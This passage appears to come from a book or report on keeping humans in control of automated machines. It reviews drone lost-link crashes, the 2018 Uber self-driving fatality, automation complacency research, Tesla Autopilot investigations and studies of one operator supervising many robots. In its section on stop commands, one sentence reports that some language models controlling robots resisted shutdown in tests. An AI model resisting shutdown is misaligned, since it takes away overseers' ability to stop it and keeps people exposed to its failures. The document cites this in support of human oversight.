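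A lost-link routine can also go out of date during the flight. The pilot who set up the CBP mission programmed a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, which suited the area around the airfield. Nobody increased it when the drone moved on to the border, where its reserved airspace ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. Even with a working engine, the drone could have descended into other aircraft's airspace while its crew expected it to be at 15,000 feet. The NTSB found that the pilots did not know what path the drone would initially take after losing its link. A contractor had picked the route using satellite images from a website, some up to three years old, and neither the contractor nor CBP checked in any other way that it avoided populated areas.

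An out-of-date lost-link routine destroyed a U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, the military version of the Predator B, in May 2017. According to the Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the drone was returning to a base in the Middle East or Central Asia. One crew had flown the mission by satellite, and a second took over by direct radio to land the aircraft. Each crew had its own lost-link routine, which the Air Force calls an emergency mission. The landing pilot tried to send his to the aircraft and saw a message that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He had two more opportunities to send it but did not, and he later told his crew that the emergency mission was "good".

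About 20 minutes after the handover, another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the aircraft's signal, so the landing crew could no longer see what it was doing. Following their emergency procedure, they switched off their own transmitter to make the aircraft fly its emergency mission. It flew the first crew's version, which led away from the airfield and back towards the mission area. The transmitters whose signals the landing crew needed were switched off. The aircraft did not have enough fuel for the whole route and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost its signal. No injuries were reported.

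Like the 2017 crew, the Nogales crew could not tell what its aircraft was doing and deliberately gave up control because it trusted the stored routine more than its own commands. The 2017 crew had better grounds for this, since it was following the correct procedure, but it was wrong about which instructions were on board. The message on the screen contributed to this mistake because it confirmed that the station was sending the new routine, not that the aircraft had received it.

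### The Reaper over Afghanistan, 2009

On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost its satellite link to its pilot in the United States and flew towards Tajikistan. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article by Chivers, Gall and colleagues based on leaked military records, reports that commanders then sent an F-15E fighter to shoot it down. Ground controllers chose an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link then came back, but too late to save the aircraft, so the controllers steered it into a remote mountainside.

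*Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the U.S. Air Force statement issued soon after the crash, is vaguer, saying that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the drone down. It reports no civilian injuries or damage to civilian property. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*) that commanders gave the order to shoot the drone down only after exhausting every option for regaining control. The magazine calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

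None of these accounts explains why the link failed or why the Reaper headed for the border. It may have been following an out-of-date emergency mission, like the Reaper lost in 2017, or no emergency mission at all. The second possibility is realistic, since an Air Force Predator lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 and crashed without attempting its emergency mission, according to C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*.

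### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than 3,000 pounds, at its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reported. The helicopter should have returned to base automatically, but it veered north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

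Captain Tim Dunigan of the Navy told reporters that the unmanned Navy helicopter had flown 23 miles the wrong way, according to The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010). Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that it flew without guidance for more than half an hour. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the Navy said the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington and notified the Federal Aviation Administration. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* adds that it was at 2,000 feet, with no reported conflicts with manned aircraft.

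The Fire Scout's operators restored the link by moving to another ground control station, then landed the aircraft at a nearby Navy field. A rear admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", and The Register reported that a user's action had also contributed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and later announced that it had fixed the software.

The Fire Scout and the Reaper both flew off course and their operators could not correct them, which makes them clearer examples of runaway behaviour than the Nogales drone. The Fire Scout's operators regained control through a backup station because the helicopter was still in range when they tried it. CBP's crew also had a working backup station, and could have used it if they had thought of it before they switched off the terminal.

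### What a stop command requires

The middle position of the condition lever at Nogales was in effect a stop command. The lever was within the pilot's reach, the link carried the command, and the engine shut down at once. The drone crashed because it needed the engine to stay in the air. A stop command protects people only if the link works, someone can reach the control, the machine responds, and it has a safe way to stop.

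Engineers can make a ground robot less dependent on the link by designing it to halt whenever the link drops. But the robot then also halts for every brief interruption, wherever it is, and a network failure could halt a whole fleet at once. Aircraft usually have a second link, which only helps if the two do not fail together. At Nogales they did, because the engine failure also shut down the drone's satellite equipment. The NTSB therefore asked CBP to keep essential systems powered after an engine failure and to find a way to restart the engine without line-of-sight radio. In 2009 the Air Force had to stop its Reaper with a missile, an option few robot owners have.

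A backup link is also of little use if no one can turn it on. The landing crew in 2017 had switched off their Reaper's satellite modem two minutes after taking over, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work. When the landing crew lost contact, they asked for help by satellite, but the modem could only be turned back on by a command over the radio link they had just lost. The checklist did not require them to switch it off until after landing. Leaving it on would have taken some of the first crew's time but kept them available to help during the riskiest part of the flight.

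A machine can fail to do what its operators want without intending to. The Fire Scout's software did not carry out the return that its programmers had planned, and the 2017 Reaper carried out the wrong instructions. Some language models running robots have also resisted shutdown in tests. In all these cases, an operator who sends a command or programs one in advance still has to check what the machine does next.

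The way a robot stops can also cause harm. Under CBP's routine, a drone that lost its link circled until its fuel ran out and fell wherever that happened. The NTSB wanted it to head for a place where it could crash without hurting anyone. A crew that still has a link may be able to do better. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a 2025 flight in which a damaged wire cut off a Reaper's fuel system. Its crew flew it without power for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing, after which US forces destroyed it. The Nogales drone glided for longer, with nobody at the controls. On the ground, a robotaxi in San Francisco worsened a pedestrian's injuries in 2023 by pulling over after a collision.

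## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show.

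Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal that would have worked. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information, and the pilot at Nogales misunderstood his controls.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The car was in the right-hand lane, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk.

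| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, labels her an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 | Stationary vehicle | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
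| 2.6 | Stationary bicycle | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, with no room to steer around it; system starts a one-second pause before braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; an alert sounds and the system begins a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |
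| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The system detected Herzberg early but never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept identifying her as a pedestrian. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

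Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a crash would take harder or more sudden braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the pause ended, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

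When the one-second pause began, the car was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg. Tempe police estimated that it could slow at 0.92 g, and at that rate it would need about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked hard immediately, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a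 dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so the two systems could have run together before the crash.

### What an attentive operator could have done

According to ABC15, Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in the dashboard video, which seems to support Vasquez because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. A police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

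The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was finishing a curve. It came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious, because the car needed about 70 feet to stop and so could have travelled another 173 feet before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. Either interval would probably have been long enough for a driver watching the road to react.

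Vasquez looked down toward the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but one lap earlier. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log recorded no activity at the time, and according to the streaming provider's records, a television show was playing throughout the trip. The phone was outside the view of the camera that filmed her.

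About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Given that reaction time, an alert at the start of the one-second pause would probably have come too late. An alert could help only if the system recognised a problem early enough for her to act, and it recognised the danger of hitting Herzberg too late.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

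### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in every test car. The one behind the wheel watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual the car did. That autumn, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was still using two people, according to Fortune (2019).

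A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. Working alone, the driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB concluded that the tablet had made recording easier but that the lone driver had more to do.

Uber relied on rules to keep lone operators attentive. It banned phones and told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward in the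 last quarter of 2017.

If occasional checks caught 18 people, phone use was probably much more common than Uber knew. The company had evidence that its operators struggled to keep watching, and it removed the second operator anyway.

### Why rare failures are hard to watch for

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's long periods of looking away to automation complacency. Two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first direct evidence that such complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

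For some participants, the routine always caught the same proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. This group included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability itself made people check less. Varying reliability may have given people a reason to keep checking.

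When monitoring was participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This makes it harder to explain the Tempe crash with these experiments, because Vasquez's official job was mostly monitoring. But the participants worked in half-hour sessions with enough failures to measure how many they caught. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times and could expect long stretches in which nothing happened. She also gave herself a second task by streaming the show. The results fit the case best if boredom leads operators to take up other tasks that compete with monitoring.

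Such an operator gets little feedback. Vasquez's two passes along the stretch where the crash happened were about 23.5 minutes apart, so 73 laps would take about 29 hours. If the car needed rescuing at random, once every 100 hours on average, about three-quarters of operators would get through 29 hours without an emergency. If each emergency left four seconds to react, the operator would need to intervene in only one four-second period in 90,000.

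Suppose an operator looks away a third of the time. She will still be watching during two emergencies out of three, so on average she will drive 300 hours before missing one. At 30 hours a week, her habit will seem harmless for ten weeks.

Improving the car can make this worse. Suppose the original car needs the operator to intervene in an emergency once every 100 hours. If she looks away 5 percent of the time, she will miss one emergency every 2,000 hours. If engineers made the car ten times more reliable, it would need her only once every 1,000 hours. But if she stopped watching altogether as a result, she would miss every emergency, which is twice as many as before. Real operators may not become that careless, but making the car safer does not guarantee that the car and operator together will be safer.

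*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and knew the system's limits. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash.

### Tesla Autopilot

Vasquez was paid to supervise a prototype. Tesla owners do a similar job in their own cars, unpaid and usually without special training. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

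The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA looked closely at camera video, crash recorders and logs from 446 crashes, and reviewed 510 more incidents that had come in under a federal reporting order. The results are in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation. Investigators set aside 489 of the 956 crashes, for example because there was too little data, Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. They divided the other 467 into three groups:

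| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |

In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 incidents had at least five seconds to avoid the hazard but did not brake or steer. That is more time than an attentive driver would have had on the straight road in Tempe.

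These figures show that many supervisors failed even when they had time to act. They don't measure how often Autopilot drivers fail to pay attention, because they leave out every trip on which a driver corrected the car and nothing happened. They also don't compare Autopilot with ordinary driving, in which people also look at their phones. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between how much of the driving Autopilot did and how weakly it checked that someone was watching. The agency called this a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

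The 111 crashes in the last row seem to have a different cause, possibly mode confusion. A driver who nudges the wheel hard enough to switch off automatic steering may think the car is still steering itself. Tesla's remedy was meant to reduce mode confusion as well as improve the warnings.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to install this remedy. According to Teslarati, it adds checks when drivers turn on automatic steering, and drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention can eventually lose access to the feature. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked.

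Drivers have continued to misuse the technology since then. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Secretary about an NBC News report on 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers block the cabin camera or confuse it with hats and sunglasses. Videos like these show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, and some may be staged.

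NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which can change lanes and obey traffic signals but still needs a driver to supervise it. The agency opened one investigation in October 2025, into traffic violations and crashes, and escalated another in March 2026, covering 3.2 million cars, because the system might not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. The second concern resembles the Tempe failure, in which Uber's system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before.

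Cars also continue to crash with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2024 Model Y that left a Missouri motorway. Tesla's partly redacted filing confirms that its driver-assistance system was on. That alone does not show whether the driver was inattentive or whether any alert sounded, and outsiders need both facts to judge the safeguards.

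### Whether monitoring restores attention

After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited each operator to four hours behind the wheel per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. Uber used the reports for coaching, and the system probably works well for this purpose, because operators who know that a supervisor will see every long look away have a good reason not to start watching a show.

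The chime is less useful as a last-second warning. Vasquez's final look down began about six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, she would have had about one second to look up, recognise Herzberg and brake before the point after which the NTSB estimated she could not stop in time, or nearly two seconds by the less cautious estimate. In the last three minutes, only seven of her 23 looks down lasted three seconds or more. The chime would not have sounded for the other 16, although together they may have taken up much of her attention.

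Critics of attention monitoring can point to drivers who seemed engaged by the car's measure but weren't watching the road. Earlier in its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined crashes involving emergency vehicles and the people working around them, which were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, 11 of the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all.

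Hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at something else. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better, and would have detected that Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds. But a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else, just as the plant operators Bainbridge described could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Both methods measure behavior that usually accompanies attention, but a driver can learn to behave that way while inattentive.

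At best, therefore, monitoring can prevent the most obvious lapses, such as sleeping or watching a show, which probably cause many of the worst crashes. It cannot ensure that an operator who is looking at the road will recognise a rare emergency and respond within two seconds. Someone also has to act on the results. Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez on the night of the crash, but nobody was checking the recordings.

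Some critics doubt that hands-free driving should be presented as a safety feature. According to Claims Journal, the NTSB said in April 2026 that hands-free systems do not improve safety.

### Who took the blame

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, David Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce her conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

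A person in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

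Vasquez's case fits the idea in some ways. She was the only person who faced criminal charges, but she did not choose the one-second pause, the loss of Volvo's automatic braking, the removal of the second operator or the software that discarded Herzberg's path. Each of these decisions removed a chance to save Herzberg and left more to the person behind the wheel.

The idea fits less well here because Vasquez had real control. She could see the road, had time to brake, and knew that Uber banned phones. The Patriot crews are a better example, since they had done what the Army trained them to do and had little way to discover the computer's mistake. Vasquez was not merely a scapegoat, because streaming a show while supervising a two-tonne prototype was entirely her decision.

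Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused the company of complacency too. Vasquez had stopped watching the road, and Uber had similarly reduced its oversight by removing the second operator when its cars seemed to be doing well.

When Tesla drivers behaved similarly, NHTSA instead treated the misuse as a weakness in the product because it was foreseeable, and Tesla had to recall the cars. A recall gives the company a reason to change the design, whereas prosecuting a driver mainly encourages other drivers to be careful. If complacency is as hard to train away as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, changing the design is likely to prevent more deaths than prosecuting drivers.

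## Experiments with one person and many robots

Vasquez and the pilot at Nogales each supervised one machine. Companies and armed forces want one person to supervise many, and since the early 2000s researchers have tried to work out how many robots one person can handle.

### The fan-out formula

A robot usually becomes less useful the longer its operator ignores it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user chooses. It works well until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and does nothing until the user gives it another instruction.

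Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined the two quantities that matter. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long, on average, the person must then spend with it to restore peak performance. While one robot works alone, the person can help others. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of others, and adding the original robot gives the fan-out:

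fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. Its fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five. The operator spends 15 seconds on each of the five robots and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

Crandall and colleagues judge whether one person can handle a team of different robots by checking that each robot can work alone for as long as the operator needs to help all the others. Suppose each of four robots takes 15 seconds to help. Three can work alone for a minute, but the fourth, a drone, needs attention after 20 seconds. Helping the other three takes 45 seconds, so by this test the team is too much for one person.

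A higher fan-out is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it may also get less done. A robot that could follow instructions written in formal logic might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than they saved.

Interaction time is also hard to measure, because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell whether a user is planning or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how many robots people could run and how long each robot stayed active, and used the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

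### Waiting for the operator

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait while the operator decides what to do with it, or while the operator helps another robot. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs anything. All of this lengthens each intervention, so the formula becomes:

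fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting per intervention, the fan-out in the example falls from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation in which one person supervised several identical drones at different levels of automation. Including the waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. In the most automated version, the drones acted unless the operator objected, the same kind of veto that Patriot crews had in automatic mode. Lost awareness still cut capacity by 36 percent in this version, even though the veto should have shortened the queues. In the example, a 36 percent cut would reduce five robots to about three, and a 67 percent cut to fewer than two.

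The sample was small and the task was specific, so these percentages are a poor guide to other robots. The cause of the waiting is the more useful finding. Even when automation handles routine decisions, operators still have to keep track of the robots, and the time this takes can limit the size of the fleet.

Cummings had also tested how many missiles one person could redirect in flight. In her simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to change the plan. They coped with up to 12, but with 16 their performance and situation awareness fell markedly. The results suggested that performance suffers once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

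The basic formula exceeds that threshold because it assigns enough robots to keep the operator busy all the time. Each robot in the example takes up 15 seconds of every 75, or 20 percent of the operator's time. Three robots would take up 60 percent, below the 70 percent threshold, but four would take up 80 percent.

### When the formula fails

Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper limit for identical robots whose performance doesn't depend on one another. The calculation also works best when robots need help predictably. If the five robots in the example needed help at random, each would wait about 19 seconds per request, even though the operator would be idle for a fifth of the time. (This standard queueing calculation keeps the same average neglect and interaction times but assumes they follow exponential distributions, a common model for unpredictable events.) If all five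 needed help at once, as groups of robotaxis later did in San Francisco and Wuhan, the last one helped would wait a minute.

Real operators also misjudge which robot needs them. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, a study of humanoid soccer robots, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) noted that the formula assumes ideal switching from one robot to the next and ignores false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich found that users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. Complacent operators presumably step in later, which makes their fleets look easier to supervise than they are.

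For safety, the formula's biggest weakness is that it uses averages. The hypothetical test car needs rescuing once every 100 hours and leaves its driver four seconds to react. If each rescue takes 15 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 24,001 cars. One person might well have enough working hours to deal with that many emergencies, but could not notice and understand each one within four seconds. Fan-out can therefore help a company plan staffing for robots that stop safely and wait, but it is of little use for robots that keep moving when something is wrong.

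### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups of robots in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN during the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an Army training town at Fort Campbell. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose developers used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

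The Raytheon team used small drones and ground vehicles that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a robot until it reached a "medic".

The commander could not see the robots and worked in a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the town. Commanders mostly chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software could then pick suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University news release, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. Because one instruction could send out a whole group, the commander's effort depended more on the number of instructions than on the number of robots. This largely explains how the team could use so many more robots than earlier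 experiments had.

Two commanders took turns over the 12 recorded shifts. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks trained in earlier experiments converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. Every five seconds, the software combined them into an overall score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

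Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range. That adds up to roughly half an hour out of 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No estimate was low enough to count as underload, so the commanders did not have the long stretches with little to do that Vasquez had in Tempe.

The busiest shift was on 16 November, when important visitors came to watch. One commander had 91 real vehicles and was supposed to keep as many moving as possible. During the 35-minute visit, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Vehicles that took off together got in each other's way, so they lacked the independence that fan-out requires. The commander usually let them sort this out themselves, but intervened sooner while the visitors were watching.

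The highest estimate came seven minutes into that shift, as the commander tried to find out which vehicles were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The shift's longest overload lasted just over three and a half minutes, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. Both episodes fit Cummings and Mitchell's finding that keeping track of the robots takes up much of an operator's capacity.

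Both commanders also said that choosing individual vehicles by hand added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the software's choices were unreliable. In an early shift, the software assigned real and simulated drones interchangeably, so the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

#### How far to trust the result

The 3 percent figure could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which they expected to be a major part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone, which may well be too low for a swarm. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. On the other hand, stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software seems to have counted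 some of this as physical effort.

The commanders were also unusually well prepared. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the dispatch software. The commander on 16 November deployed 103 different vehicles, but up to 30 of them were simulated, and a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. For the largest shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, the two commanders shared the work. The exercise therefore supports the claim that an expert with a support crew can direct about 100 vehicles, some of them simulated, over a shift, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

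That is still a considerable achievement. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. In a typical mission, the commander sent vehicles to survey the town, used their findings to locate an important target, and then sent others to secure it. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander could issue new tactics. But the researchers measured workload in much more detail than the quality of decisions, so the study cannot show how many problems the commanders missed.

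#### When the network failed

The clearest loss of control, on 17 November, had little to do with the number of robots. In gusts of 28 mph, the mobile network connecting the vehicles failed repeatedly. The team launched real and simulated vehicles at 1.31 p.m., but the commander's display did not show their positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the others, but the commander could not issue tactics until the position data came back about four minutes after launch. The recall began at 1.37.

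During this period the commander knew that something was wrong and what to do about it, but could not make the drones respond. Supervising fewer drones would not have helped. Another commander said "we were flying blind" of a time when position data arrived at least half a minute late and the team kept sending orders anyway.

#### A supervisor who caught the robots' mistakes

One person with several robots can also notice errors that the robots miss. In DARPA's contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves, each team could have only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement. At the first event, its supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The supervisor could also send a robot to look more closely at a promising area. This work increased substantially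 as the fleet grew, until a series of small improvements to the interface reduced it.

### Whether better displays help

Researchers have recently looked for ways to help one person follow more robots. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to a view of the real room. The pilots used a three-dimensional model of a city to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers tested the pilots' awareness with questions about the situation, which measure what people know rather than how confident they feel.

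The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones. With more, their mental load increased, and they stopped following the whole fleet and instead reacted to problems as they came up. This may be a sensible way to cope, but operators who work this way, like robotaxi assistants, depend on the software to recognise a problem and raise an alert.

An early version of the display zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and then followed it. Pilots could take control more quickly, but they said they lost sight of the wider mission, so the designers changed to a gentler zoom. The study compared fleet sizes rather than displays, so it does not show whether the model works better than ordinary screens.

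Wang and colleagues tested a vibrating vest, and participants rated their awareness higher with it than with screens alone, even when the researchers had switched the screens off. These ratings are hard to take at face value, because a vibration can show where a threat is coming from but conveys much less information than a camera. Each participant also monitored only one vehicle at a time, so the benefit might disappear if ten robots sent vibrations to the same vest.

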